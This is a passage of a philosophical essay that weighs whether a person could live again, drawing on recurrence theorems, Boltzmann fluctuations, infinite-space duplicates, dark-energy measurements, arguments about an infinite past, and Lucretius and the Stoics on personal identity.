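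Loew's mistake barely affects his main argument, because he needs only a duplicate of you as you were shortly before your death, a state that will already have occurred. But the mistake matters to anyone who hopes for new years of life instead of a replay. Of the states that match your last moments within the tolerance, most may lead to your death and a few to your recovery. The theorem guarantees a return to this set of states, but every return could be to a state that leads to your death. An ergodic system also reaches the states that lead to your recovery, provided that their volume is above zero. Algon's hope of a longer life therefore depends on ergodicity or on laws that involve real chance.

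*Eternal Recurrence* gives another argument, which doesn't use Poincaré's theorem. Huemer takes the probability of finding a system in a region at a random time to be the long-run share of time it spends there. If that share is zero, he argues, you should have zero credence that the system is there. If it is above zero, the system must pass through the region infinitely often. So if it is rational to have any credence that a system is in some state, the system must return to that state.

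His own example of two particles shows the problem with this. The particles spend 0 per cent of infinite time less than two metres apart. Yet someone who has just measured the distance as one metre should be confident that the particles are less than two metres apart now. The long-run share of time is a reasonable credence only for someone who has no idea when they are looking.

### Zermelo against Boltzmann

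Poincaré used his theorem to study the stability of planetary orbits, but it also raised a problem for the theory of heat. The second law of thermodynamics holds that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases. Perfume spreads through a room and does not gather itself back into the bottle. Ludwig Boltzmann had tried to explain this law by the motion of molecules. In 1896, the mathematician Zermelo objected in *On a Theorem of Dynamics and the Mechanical Theory of Heat* that, by the theorem, a gas of molecules must return close to its initial state. Its entropy must then return too, so the entropy cannot keep increasing. Zermelo concluded that physicists had to change either the second law or the mechanical theory. He trusted the second law more because it summarised a large body of experimental facts.

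Poincaré had already described this consequence, although Zermelo believed he had not noticed it. In a passage reproduced in *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021), Poincaré wrote that a bounded mechanical universe would reach a kind of death, with everything at the same temperature. It would eventually leave that state, but the more molecules it had, the longer this would take.

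Boltzmann accepted the theorem but denied that it contradicted his theory. He had earlier rejected the possibility of such recurrences, according to *Poincare Recurrence Theorem* (2001), a short history of the dispute, but he now described them as rare fluctuations. A gas is almost always very close to equilibrium, the settled state in which its large-scale properties no longer change. It occasionally moves away, and large departures are much rarer than small ones. He granted that a few special gases never reach equilibrium, such as one whose molecules all start by moving straight back and forth between two opposite walls. In his reply, he compared Zermelo to a dice player who works out that 1,000 ones in a row are possible, then decides that his dice must be loaded because he has never seen it happen.

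Boltzmann also estimated how long a cubic centimetre of air would take to return to an earlier state. He assumed that it held 10¹⁸ molecules, about a 27th of the modern figure, with initial speeds of 500 metres per second and a total of 2 × 10²⁷ collisions a second. He counted a molecule as having returned if it was inside a cube 10⁻⁷ centimetres wide around its original position and each component of its velocity was within a metre per second of the original. He then counted the combinations of velocities that the total energy allows, and supposed that the gas goes through all of them, one per collision, before it returns. The number of seconds this takes has many times 10¹⁸ digits. Matching the positions as well multiplies that number by another of similar size. For comparison, he imagined that every star visible through the best telescope had as many planets as the Sun, that each planet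 had as many people as the Earth, and that each person lived for 10¹⁸ years. Their lifetimes added together, in seconds, would be a number with fewer than 50 digits.

Zermelo replied that Boltzmann had not explained why entropy increases. The laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, so Boltzmann had to assume that systems start in states of low entropy, which was what he needed to prove. In 1897, Boltzmann acknowledged making this assumption about our part of the universe and said that no one should expect to derive it from anything deeper. Zermelo was right that mechanics alone does not supply it. But both men agreed that a mechanical gas in a closed container would return to an earlier state. Boltzmann's defence was that this would take too long for anyone to see, but that does not matter to an argument that assumes endless time.

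Boltzmann was more cautious about the universe as a whole, because he doubted that anyone could know whether its space, energy and number of particles are finite. He speculated that most of the universe might be dead and in equilibrium, while regions the size of our galaxy occasionally leave equilibrium for a relatively short time and can contain life. Living beings could then keep appearing even if the universe as a whole never returned to an earlier state.

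### How long the wait is

Poincaré's proof gives no estimate of the wait, as *The recurrence time in quantum mechanics* (2015) notes. In 1947, Mark Kac found that if you check an ergodic system at regular intervals, the average number of checks from one visit to a region to the next is one divided by the region's share of the total volume. If the region makes up a thousandth of the volume, the system is there at about 1,000 of every million checks, so the visits are 1,000 checks apart on average.

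Suppose ten molecules move around a small box, and you check them once every millisecond, which gives them time to mix between checks. Each molecule is equally likely to be in the left or right half. All ten are on the left in 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the phase space, so you will find them there about once a second. For 100 molecules, the share is 1/2¹⁰⁰, and the average wait is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ milliseconds, or 4 × 10¹⁹ years. That is roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

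If the system is not ergodic, the average wait for a return is the same or shorter, because the system can reach fewer states. The average wait is finite because the total volume is finite, unlike for a random walk on an endless line, where it is infinite.

Entropy gives a quick way to calculate these shares. In Boltzmann's theory, the entropy of a state is a constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the volume of its region of phase space. If a fluctuation lowers the entropy by S, measured in units of k, the region is smaller by a factor of e^S, so the probability of finding the system there is about e^(−S). With all 100 molecules on the left, S is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, and e^(−S) equals 1/2¹⁰⁰.

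The same rule applies to everyday objects. Imagine two glasses side by side, sealed off from everything else, each holding 250 grams of water at 20 °C. If enough heat passes between them by chance to make one a thousandth of a degree warmer and the other a thousandth of a degree cooler, the total entropy falls by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing this by k, which is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, gives an S of about 9 × 10¹⁴. The probability of this change, which is too small for an ordinary thermometer to detect, is about one in a number with nearly 400 trillion digits.

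Building a person out of scattered particles would lower the entropy by far more. But S would still be finite, so e^(−S) would be above zero. In a closed system that stays at equilibrium, this probability does not fall with time, so its sum over endless periods is infinite. If the system is also ergodic, the fluctuation happens infinitely often with probability one. Under this formula, small fluctuations are much more common than large ones, so lone brains form by chance far more often than people with a planet to live on.

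### Quantum systems

The real world follows quantum mechanics, which has its own recurrence theorem for isolated systems. The state of such a system is a combination of parts, each with a definite energy. The size of each part stays the same, but its phase turns like one of Simmel's wheels, at a speed proportional to its energy. There are many more phases than Simmel had wheels, and the system returns when they all come back close to where they started.

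Wallace proves that every state returns, to within any tolerance, if the possible energies are discrete (separated by gaps), with a lowest energy and only finitely many in any finite range. There may be infinitely many energies, but all except a finite number contribute too little to matter. This theorem is stronger than the classical one because it has no exceptions. There is even a single waiting time after which all states below a given average energy return. In *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind add that the average values of measurable quantities also return.

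A system confined to a finite space generally has discrete energies. For example, an electron that moves along a line between two walls returns exactly to its earlier state after a time of 8mL²/h, where m is its mass, L is the distance between the walls and h is Planck's constant. That takes about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds if the walls are a nanometre apart, and about three hours if they are a metre apart. Each doubling of the distance quadruples the time and narrows the gaps between the energies. Without walls, the energies form a continuous range and the electron never returns. So even in quantum mechanics, something must confine the system for it to return.

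A complete return also takes much longer in quantum physics than in classical physics. *Thermalization and prethermalization in isolated quantum systems* (2017) estimates that the classical wait typically grows exponentially with the volume of the system, while the quantum wait grows as an exponential of an exponential. The number of energies that matter grows exponentially with volume, and each one adds a phase that has to return to nearly its starting position. If every phase must come within a hundredth of a turn, each extra phase makes the wait about 50 times longer. A duplicate of you would not require a complete return, though. The matter in one place would only have to take the right form, whatever the state of the rest of the system.

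### Closed universes that cannot return

A closed universe has a finite amount of space but no edge, like the surface of the Earth. Frank Tipler proved in 1979 that certain closed universes never return to an earlier state, despite their finite size. His proof uses general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, in which space itself can expand and contract. *The Copernican Principle in Compact Spacetimes* gives the condition as ρ + 3p > 0, where ρ is the energy density and p is the pressure, in suitable units, which means that gravity attracts. In a typical universe of this kind, the states at two different times can't be identical or even arbitrarily close.

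Galloway (1984) proves in *Splitting Theorems for Spatially Closed Space-Times* that if a closed universe repeats itself periodically and gravity never repels, its space can never change shape or size. Because gravity pulls matter together, if all of space were contracting at some moment, every possible path into the future would end after a finite time, as in a big crunch. If all of space were expanding, every path into the past would end in the same way. A universe that repeats forever can do neither, so it must have moments when space is, in a precise sense, neither expanding nor contracting. The geometry of space stays fixed between any two such moments, so endless cycles of expansion and contraction are impossible under these conditions.

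In 1970, Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose showed that in a closed universe with attractive gravity, some path of matter or light must generally come to an end. *Lifetimes of spherically symmetric closed universes* restates their theorem. So although a closed universe has a finite amount of space, it may not have the endless time that the argument depends on.

None of this rules out recurrence in our universe. Tipler's theorem does not apply if space is infinite, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) warns against extending any recurrence theorem to the universe as a whole. Gravity also does not attract on the largest scales, because dark energy, about 70 per cent of the universe's energy, has a pressure of about minus its energy density, which makes ρ + 3p negative for the whole universe. But the same repulsion drives distant galaxies apart, like Huemer's two particles, and endless expansion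 removes the finite volume that Poincaré's theorem requires. Poincaré's theorem might still apply if the part of the universe within our reach counts as a finite system, as some physicists have argued for de Sitter space, the nearly empty state that our universe seems to be approaching.

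## Whether our universe offers endless chances

Astronomers have measured the shape and contents of space as far as telescopes can reach, and have traced its expansion back over most of its history. The claim that space and time continue without limit is an extrapolation from those measurements. Any account of how a very old, empty universe would behave is conjecture, because it depends on untested physics. Premise C relies on the measurements, the extrapolation and the conjecture, and it requires endless chances as well as endless space and time.

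### Duplicates in infinite space

Blanqui could not explain why nature should produce every type of world before repeating one. Modern cosmology has a better answer, which is that the starting conditions were random. Quantum fluctuations made some parts of the early universe slightly denser than others, and gravity turned the denser parts into galaxies. According to *Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003), these fluctuations give every possible starting arrangement a nonzero chance. Distant regions are then like independent throws of the same many-sided die, so in infinite space every arrangement comes up infinitely often.

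Ellis and Brundrit published an early version of this argument in 1979, and *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space* (Soler Gil and Alfonseca, 2013) sets it out step by step. If space is infinite and matter fills it evenly, there are infinitely many planets. Ellis and Brundrit assume that the probability of life like ours is above zero and would stay above zero under slightly different conditions. DNA molecules are limited in length, so only finitely many kinds of organism are possible, and infinitely many planets would hold infinitely many copies of each. Ellis and Brundrit grant that our existence does not prove that the probability is above zero.

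Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that there are more possible histories than planets. Planets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but in classical physics the possible histories are too numerous to list this way, so every planet could have a different history. This objection applies to exact repetition, but not to repetition within a small tolerance. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 may never repeat exactly, but if you pick enough of them, some will almost certainly match to any given number of decimal places. Soler Gil and Alfonseca also argue that histories close to ours have probability zero, because they fill a finite volume in an infinite space of possibilities. This would follow only if probability were spread evenly over the infinite space, which is impossible.

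Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one* (2001), use quantum mechanics to argue for exact repetition. They take a region the size of our observable universe and follow it from the time light could first travel freely. They divide its space and time into small cells, and the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. A history lists the bin each quantity falls into in each cell. Quantum mechanics limits how small the cells and bins can usefully be. Even with the smallest cells they consider, there are about 10^244 cells and at most roughly e^(10^244) histories, a finite number.

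Inflation is a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe. In most models it never stops everywhere at once, and each area where it has stopped is infinite and contains infinitely many regions. Since these regions develop independently, *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* concludes that every possible history occurs in infinitely many of them with probability one.

Garriga and Vilenkin describe their argument as "far from being a rigorous proof". The main difficulty is gravity, which lets matter become arbitrarily dense and so could make the number of bins infinite. They put all extreme densities into a single bin, because people could not tell such histories apart. Soler Gil and Alfonseca object that every history passed through an extreme density at the Big Bang. However, the count starts later, when the density was already low. Their doubt about infinite space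 is harder to answer, because inflation has passed several observational tests but none of them shows that it continues forever somewhere else.

### How far away the nearest copy is

A box with ten slots, each either full or empty, can be filled in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. If randomly filled boxes are stacked in every direction, you should expect to search about a thousand of them, a block ten boxes wide, ten deep and ten high, to find a match for a given box.

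Tegmark applies this method to a region the size of the observable universe. He calculates that at temperatures below 100 million degrees, the region has room for about 10^115 protons. If each space can be full or empty, there are 2^(10^115) arrangements. The distance to the nearest match, measured in widths of the region, is about the cube root of that number, which he rounds to 10^(10^115) metres. Taking the cube root only divides the exponent by three, and changing metres to light years only subtracts 16 from it.

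Tegmark estimates that your nearest identical copy is about 10^(10^29) metres away. The exponent is close to the number of protons and neutrons in a human body, which is about 4 × 10²⁸. He thinks the copy is probably much closer, though, because planet formation and evolution make people far more common than they would be if atoms were arranged at random.

Most of these copies would not help someone who hopes to live again. Garriga and Vilenkin note that, on the most natural clock for the universe, all these regions begin at the same time, so a region with exactly our history contains a copy of you who is alive now. Other copies would live later on that clock. A planet like Earth could form a billion years after ours, and infinite space would contain infinitely many such planets.

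But relativity gives no absolute time order to two events if light from neither can reach the other. Light would take around 10^(10^29) years to reach the copy in Tegmark's estimate, and ordinary stars will have burned out long before then. Light from your death therefore can't reach the copy's birth, nor can light from its birth reach your death, so which comes first depends on how you compare times across that distance. Infinite space gives you distant duplicates, but none that live after you by every way of comparing times.

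### Why flat space may still be finite

The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space and to more in closed space, which curves like the surface of a sphere. Astronomers test whether space is curved using the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This radiation has slightly hotter and colder spots whose true size physicists can calculate, and curvature would make them look larger or smaller.

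The result is a number that is zero for flat space and negative for closed space. The Planck satellite's final analysis in 2018, combined with galaxy surveys, gave 0.0007 ± 0.0019. In 2025, data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, combined with measurements of the microwave background, gave 0.0023 ± 0.0011. That is about two standard errors above zero, whereas closed space would give a value below zero.

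No measurement of this kind can show that the curvature parameter is exactly zero. A value of −0.001 is within one standard error of Planck's figure and within three of DESI's. At that value, space would be finite, with only a few thousand times the volume we can see. It would be tiny compared with the distances in Tegmark's estimate, so it would be unlikely to contain a copy of you.

Even perfectly flat space can be finite. In some video games, a character who leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left. The screen is flat and has no edge the character can reach, but its area is finite. Space could be connected in the same way in all three directions. Curvature is part of space's geometry, while the way space connects to itself is its topology, and measuring one does not settle the other. Schwitzgebel conflates the two when he says that the visible universe appears "topologically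 flat".

If space wrapped around on a small enough scale, matching patterns would appear in different parts of the microwave sky. Astronomers have looked for them and found none. For the simplest shapes, a trip around space must therefore be at least about as long as the visible region is wide. If space wrapped around on a larger scale, the sky would show no matching patterns.

Duplicates also require matter to continue beyond the region we can see. Tegmark reports that the amount of matter varies by about 1 per cent between spheres of radius 10²⁵ metres, and by about one part in 100,000 on the scale of the observable universe. This uniformity is strong evidence against an island of galaxies surrounded by emptiness just beyond our view, but it does not rule out a much larger island.

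### A future with constant dark energy

In the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, dark energy is a cosmological constant (Λ), so its density never changes. Matter thins out as space grows, so dark energy eventually dominates and the universe approaches de Sitter space. With the measured value of Λ, distances there double about every 12 billion years. A horizon about 17 billion light years away surrounds each observer, and light from events beyond it never reaches them.

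Ordinary matter is unlikely to form a duplicate of you in such a universe. Each time distances double, the density of matter falls to an eighth. The chance that scattered particles will meet and form a person falls so quickly that its sum over endless time is finite. The first Borel-Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many duplicates will form.

The horizon might keep the chance of a duplicate from falling to zero. In 1977, Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that the horizon produces thermal radiation at a temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. If this radiation fluctuates as a warm gas does, the chance is tiny but constant. Maggiani's *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains* cites estimates of 10^(10^66) and 10^(10^69) years for a single Boltzmann brain to form.

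*Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* goes further and argues that the whole visible universe returns. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind treat the space inside the horizon as a sealed box with a maximum entropy of about 10^120. Its energy levels are therefore discrete, so the quantum recurrence theorem applies. After a time of order e^(10^120), a fluctuation restarts inflation, and a new universe of galaxies follows. The argument assumes that the cosmological constant never changes, that physics inside the horizon can be described without reference to anything outside, and that the laws of physics never destroy information.

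The three physicists did not welcome this result. They estimate that e^(10^100) detailed states would look like our present universe, but that only e^(10^10) of them could have grown out of inflation. In an endlessly recurring universe, nearly all worlds like ours would therefore form in some other, highly improbable way. Worlds with our chemical elements but a microwave background of 10 kelvin instead of 2.7 would also be far more common than ours. The physicists suggest that the universe may have no true cosmological constant. Anyone who uses their paper to argue that we will live again has to explain why we find ourselves in such an orderly world.

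### Whether a settled vacuum can build anything

In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014) argue that under certain assumptions de Sitter space stops changing entirely. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015), they distinguish real change from the "fluctuations" that physicists often attribute to the quantum vacuum, a term that suggests particles are constantly appearing and disappearing.

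Their example is a particle on a spring in its state of lowest energy. If you measured its position repeatedly, resetting the particle to that state each time, you would get different answers. But if you left it alone, its state would not change. The spread of possible answers describes what a measurement would find, not a particle moving around. In a box of warm gas, by contrast, the molecules do move and will sometimes gather in a corner.

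Boddy and colleagues argue that settled de Sitter space is like the particle on the spring. Any disturbance crosses the horizon and does not come back, which leaves a state that never changes. A calculation might give a chance above zero that a measuring device would find a brain there, but any device left in this space would itself reach equilibrium and stop. The space settles within tens of billions of years or so, far too soon for a brain to form by chance.

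Boddy and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state is a complete description of reality. They say that the answer depends on which interpretation is used. The second is that the space of possible quantum states has infinitely many dimensions. If it has finitely many, as it would if the region inside the horizon were a closed system, then disturbances return, and they accept that recurrences and Boltzmann brains would follow. They therefore disagree with Dyson, Kleban and Susskind about whether anything can leave that region for good, which only a theory of quantum gravity could settle.

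Another objection applies even if the number of dimensions is infinite. The state inside the horizon might look constant only because it is an average of many changing histories, some with brains in them, just as a crowd can look the same from a distance while everyone in it moves. The world outside the horizon would hold a record of which history is which. Bennett and Riedel raised this possibility, according to *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). In their 2015 paper, Boddy and colleagues offer their own rule for deciding what really happens in a quantum state only as a tentative conjecture.

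### Decay, collapse and tearing apart

De Sitter space might not last long enough for anyone to live again. The present vacuum could be unstable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If so, a small bubble of a more stable vacuum will eventually form somewhere and expand at almost the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

In *The Trouble with De Sitter Space*, Goheer, Kleban and Susskind argue that a de Sitter phase cannot last longer than its recurrence time. This limit would prevent a reliable return of the whole visible universe, but brains would still have time to form, since the limit is vastly longer than 10^(10^69) years. Bubbles would have to form much faster to prevent this, because the space between them keeps expanding and they never fill it if they are too rare. Maggiani cites Don Page's estimate that the universe would have to decay within about 20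 billion years.

Other futures are possible if dark energy changes. If it weakens enough or starts to attract, gravity could stop the expansion and pull everything together in a Big Crunch. If it grows stronger, it could tear apart galaxies, then planets and finally atoms in a Big Rip. Either would happen after a finite time. Dark energy could also fade while the universe goes on expanding. Time would then be endless, but without a permanent horizon to keep space from cooling toward absolute zero, the chance of a duplicate forming in each period could fall so fast that the chances add up to a finite total.

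### Whether dark energy is changing

Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, w is exactly −1. As space expands, dark energy thins out if w is higher than −1 and becomes denser if w is lower. Astronomers estimate w by comparing the distances of galaxies and exploding stars with how much the expansion of space has stretched their light.

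Physicists usually give the strength of the evidence in standard deviations, or sigma. If dark energy is constant, chance alone produces a 3-sigma discrepancy about once in 370 cases. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, before they announce a discovery. In 2025, DESI combined a map of 14 million galaxies with measurements of the microwave background and supernovae. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) reports that the data favoured changing dark energy by 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue.

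The evidence has become weaker since then. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that corrections to the supernova data reduced the 4.2 sigma to between 3.2 and 3.4, though it still describes the evidence as convincing. In July, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) reported 2.7 sigma without supernova data. In August, *SPT-3G D1* (2026) found that two of three supernova catalogues now gave less than 3 sigma.

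Some astronomers remain confident that dark energy is changing. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) describes a new catalogue that adds to the evidence. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard model either. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected, and mentions a remote possibility of a Big Crunch.

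The most recent test gives less support to the idea that dark energy changes over time. Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, fits DESI's galaxy distances together with two new supernova catalogues. The preference for changing dark energy is only 1.6 sigma with the larger catalogue and 2.0 sigma with the smaller. It drops to 0.25 sigma when he removes the nearest supernovae, fewer than 200, from the smaller catalogue. Most of these came from a different survey than the distant ones, and matching the brightness of near and distant supernovae requires an accuracy of about 1 per cent. He sees "no compelling case" that dark energy changes.

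The microwave background data are also uncertain, partly because some of the light scattered off electrons on its way to us. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) shows that if more of it scattered than the standard analysis assumes, the evidence for change falls below 2 sigma or disappears. Efstathiou thinks so much scattering is hard to reconcile with Planck's maps, but says the uncertainty in Planck's estimate of the scattering is also hard to determine.

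It is reasonable to suspect that dark energy is changing, but this has not yet been confirmed. Even if it were, we would learn little about premise C, because these surveys trace the universe's expansion over roughly the last 11 billion years, while the premise concerns periods of 10^(10^66) years or more. DESI describes a changing w with a simple formula suited to the past. Extending the 2025 trend into the future with this formula makes w grow without limit, but nobody proposes this as a forecast.

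### The case against extending the model forever

Maggiani argued in 2025 that cosmologists should not apply ΛCDM to such long times even if it fits every observation. He compares it to a theory that treats a solid as continuous, which works well for a steel beam but fails at about a tenth of a nanometre, the scale of individual atoms. Physicists still use that theory within its range and expect a deeper theory to apply outside it.

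Maggiani thinks ΛCDM, too, applies only within a limited range. If the model holds forever and the vacuum fluctuates, most observers with our evidence are Boltzmann brains, whose apparent memories of astronomy are accidents. The model would then undermine the evidence for it. Alternatives such as vacuum decay or fading dark energy would avoid this problem, and the times involved are far beyond anything we can observe.

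The comparison is imperfect because we know independently that steel is made of atoms, but nobody has found a physical process that makes ΛCDM fail in the distant future. The breakdown Maggiani describes concerns what we could reasonably believe, and we might live in a universe where reasonable beliefs are hard to form. He accepts that ruling out all universes full of Boltzmann brains takes a further assumption. He is right, though, that the model's success over 14 billion years is weak evidence about the next 10^(10^66) years, so its credibility does not automatically extend to Premise C.

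### Whether the past is infinite

The argument that you will live again requires only an endless future. Huemer's companion argument, which starts from your being alive now, has its full force only if the past is infinite too. He finds a beginning of time as hard to conceive as an edge of space, since one can always ask what happened a minute earlier. This intuition is not very reliable, because such questions don't always have an answer. For example, no place is a kilometre north of the North Pole.

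Huemer's other argument is that the Big Bang had extremely low entropy, so if the universe began that way, it began in an extremely improbable state. He points out that it would be far less improbable for the universe to have begun in 1950, with fossils and false memories already in place. Since nobody should believe that, he concludes that we should not accept an unexplained beginning at the Big Bang either. But an infinite past has the same problem if order arises by chance, because fluctuations that produce the world of 1950 are far more common than ones that produce a Big Bang. An infinite past avoids this problem only if some process other than chance keeps restoring low entropy.

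In 2003, Arvind Borde, Alan Guth and Alexander Vilenkin proved a theorem that limits how long the universe can have been expanding. As space expands, a coasting particle slows down relative to the matter around it. The further back you trace its path, the faster it moves and the slower relativity makes its clock run. Suppose distances double at regular intervals. Once the particle is close to the speed of light, its clock records about half as much time in each earlier interval. These times add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which totals 2. So the path reaches back only a finite time by the particle's own clock, even if the expansion seems to have lasted forever. The theorem gives the same result whenever the average rate of expansion along the path is above zero.

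The theorem shows that the expanding region has a boundary in the past, but it does not prove that time had a beginning. Something may lie beyond that boundary, such as an earlier contraction or a state that ordinary ideas of space and time do not describe. For example, the theorem allows de Sitter space in its complete form, which contracts for an infinite time before it expands.

In cyclic models, each Big Bang follows an earlier phase of the universe. Huemer lists several, including one by Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok and another by Roger Penrose, and physicists are still developing new ones, as in *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026). The theorem can still apply to such models, because the average expansion is positive if the universe expands more than it contracts in each cycle, as in Steinhardt and Turok's model.

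Huemer argues that if the past is infinite, the universe is probably cyclic, and that a cyclic universe will return as closely as you like to its present state. Neither step is secure. An infinite past could contain only one contraction followed by one expansion. Even a cyclic universe might never return close to an earlier state. If each cycle is larger than the last, for example, the range of possible states has no limit, so Poincaré's recurrence theorem does not apply.

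A cyclic universe could still provide later duplicates by chance. If every cycle starts with fresh random conditions, and the chance of a duplicate never drops below some fixed value above zero, duplicates appear infinitely often with probability one. Huemer also suggests a multiverse that keeps producing new universes, which would work the same way if those universes came after ours by every measure of time.

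### The Grim Reaper argument

Some philosophers claim to prove by logic alone that the past is finite. Their argument uses a puzzle by José Benardete. *Jeepers Reapers!* (Oppy, 2025) retells it with reapers who turn on a lamp instead of killing a victim. The lamp is off at 10:00. One reaper checks it at 10:30, another at 10:15, another halfway between 10:00 and 10:15, and so on without end. Each turns the lamp on if it is off and otherwise does nothing. By 11:00 the lamp must be on. But no reaper can have turned it on, because infinitely many others checked it earlier, and any of them would have done so first.

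Everyone agrees that this is impossible. A similar contradiction arises in an infinite past if, on every New Year's Day, a new reaper signs a book unless an earlier reaper has signed it. If no reaper ever signed, they all should have. If one did sign, no earlier reaper had, so the reaper of the year before should have signed. Defenders of the argument say that if an infinite past were possible, such a series of reapers would be possible too, so the past must be finite. They support the link between the two possibilities with a patchwork principle, roughly that if something can exist in one stretch of time, copies of it can exist in any number of other stretches.

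Oppy replies that each reaper can do its job on its own, but that a series of copies cannot all do theirs. Whether this makes the series impossible, or only means that some reapers would fail, depends on whether you already believe that infinitely many causes can affect one event, so the puzzle cannot settle that question. In *The Grim Reaper Argument is an argument for no one*, Linford and Malpass (2025) argue that nobody can consistently accept two of the premises together, because one is acceptable only to followers of Hume, who deny that there are necessary connections between separate things, and the other only to their opponents.

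If the argument did work, similar reasoning might also show that time must end. Schmid's *The End is Near* examines versions of the puzzle that run into the future and would have this result. An end to time would defeat both premise C and Huemer's argument. Since the reasoning has these flaws, it gives no good reason to reject either an infinite past or an endless future.

### Whether an infinite universe is the natural assumption

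Schwitzgebel accepts that physics does not prove the universe infinite, but thinks infinity is the most natural extension of what we know. An edge to space would require new laws governing what happens to a particle that reaches it. Closed space would avoid this problem, but we observe no curvature. As for time, he expects particles to keep moving after the stars die. He argues that if seventeen of them can meet by chance, so can seventeen million, and that given enough time, a copy of the galaxy will form.

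His case is reasonable for space, because infinite flat space is the simplest model that fits the data. A finite universe without an edge also fits, but no evidence yet favours it. Still, simplicity is only a modest reason to believe something about regions that nobody can observe.

The case for the future is weaker, because time could go on forever without providing endless chances. Accelerating expansion carries particles apart until most never meet anything again. The fluctuations that Schwitzgebel's argument requires must then come from the cosmological horizon, and if Boddy, Carroll and Pollack are right, the horizon produces none. Schwitzgebel also mentions that new rounds of inflation could produce galaxies. This would avoid the problem, but it is much more speculative than the claim that time goes on.

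The table shows what each kind of universe would provide. "Later" means that duplicates live after you however time is measured, and "distant" means that they are so far away that which life comes first depends on how time is measured.

| Universe | Duplicates | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finite space, ending in a Big Crunch or Big Rip | Neither | Space and time are both limited |
| Finite space, expanding forever with chances that fade quickly | Neither expected | Time is endless, but the total chance is finite and tiny |
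| Infinite space with random starting conditions, and either of those futures | Distant | Infinitely many regions, but no lasting chances here |
| Constant dark energy, with a closed system inside the horizon | Later | The visible universe recurs, if the vacuum lasts |
| Constant dark energy, with a vacuum that settles completely | Distant if space is infinite, otherwise neither | Nothing new forms after the vacuum settles |
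| Vacuum decay that soon fills all of space | Distant if space is infinite, otherwise neither | The old vacuum disappears before duplicates can form |
| Vacuum decay too slow to fill space | Later, if the vacuum fluctuates | The surviving vacuum keeps growing |
| Inflation that never ends elsewhere | Distant | New regions form, but beyond our reach |
| Endless future cycles with fresh random conditions | Later | Each cycle is a new trial |

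## Whether a later duplicate would be you

The Roman poet Lucretius considered premise D about two thousand years ago in *De Rerum Natura* (translated by William Ellery Leonard in 1916). He followed Epicurus in believing that people consist entirely of atoms, and he wanted to free his readers from the fear of death. In Book III he imagines that, after we die, time gathers up our matter, arranges it exactly as it is now and gives us life again. Even this would not concern us, he writes, once something had interrupted our memory of ourselves. Dickinson College Commentaries' *Nīl igitur mors est ad nōs neque pertinet hīlum* treats the return as an impossible condition. But Lucretius then says that, given how vast past time is, it is easy to believe that our atoms have often been in their present order before. He adds that we remember nothing of those earlier lives, because a break in life came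 between, and that we feel no distress about the people who lived them.

Earlier in Book III, Lucretius uses memory to argue against an immortal soul that enters the body at birth. He argues that if we had such a soul, we should remember something of its former life, and that a soul that had lost all those memories would have been through something close to death.

This is a good reason not to take comfort in returning as a baby who remembers nothing. It works less well for a duplicate of you as an adult. If the duplicate's body matches yours atom for atom, its brain does too, so it will seem to remember your childhood. Lucretius could answer that the duplicate is not really remembering, because nothing has carried the memories from your brain to the later one. He would then need a theory on which a memory's history matters as well as its content, and philosophers still disagree about whether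 it does.

### The returning Socrates

The Stoics believed that the world periodically ends in fire and forms again according to the same divine plan. Nemesius, a fourth-century Christian bishop, reports their view that Socrates will return with the same friends and fellow citizens and will suffer the same things. The Stoic Chrysippus reportedly held that the very same individuals come back, but other Stoics disagreed (Hall 2024, *Same as It Ever Was*).

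Schapiro (2026), in *Eternal Recurrence and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, explains why it was hard to settle whether a returning Socrates would be the same man. The Stoics held that two things with all their features in common are one thing. Their opponents asked whether no two grains of wheat had ever been exactly alike. By the Stoic principle, a returning Socrates who differs in no way from the first is the same man. But the principle also applies to whole world cycles. Chrysippus defined time as a dimension of the world's motion, so two cycles with the same motion seem to occupy the same time, which would make them a single cycle in which Socrates lives once.

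Some ancient writers describe a version in which the returning Socrates differs in small ways. These differences distinguish the cycles, but allowing them gives up the strict determinism that made the world repeat. Schapiro instead proposes that the divine mind recognises the end of each cycle, and that these acts of recognition put the cycles in order. He considers the objection that the acts would be exactly alike, and replies that each one brings about a different transition. This assumes there are several transitions, which is what he needed to explain.

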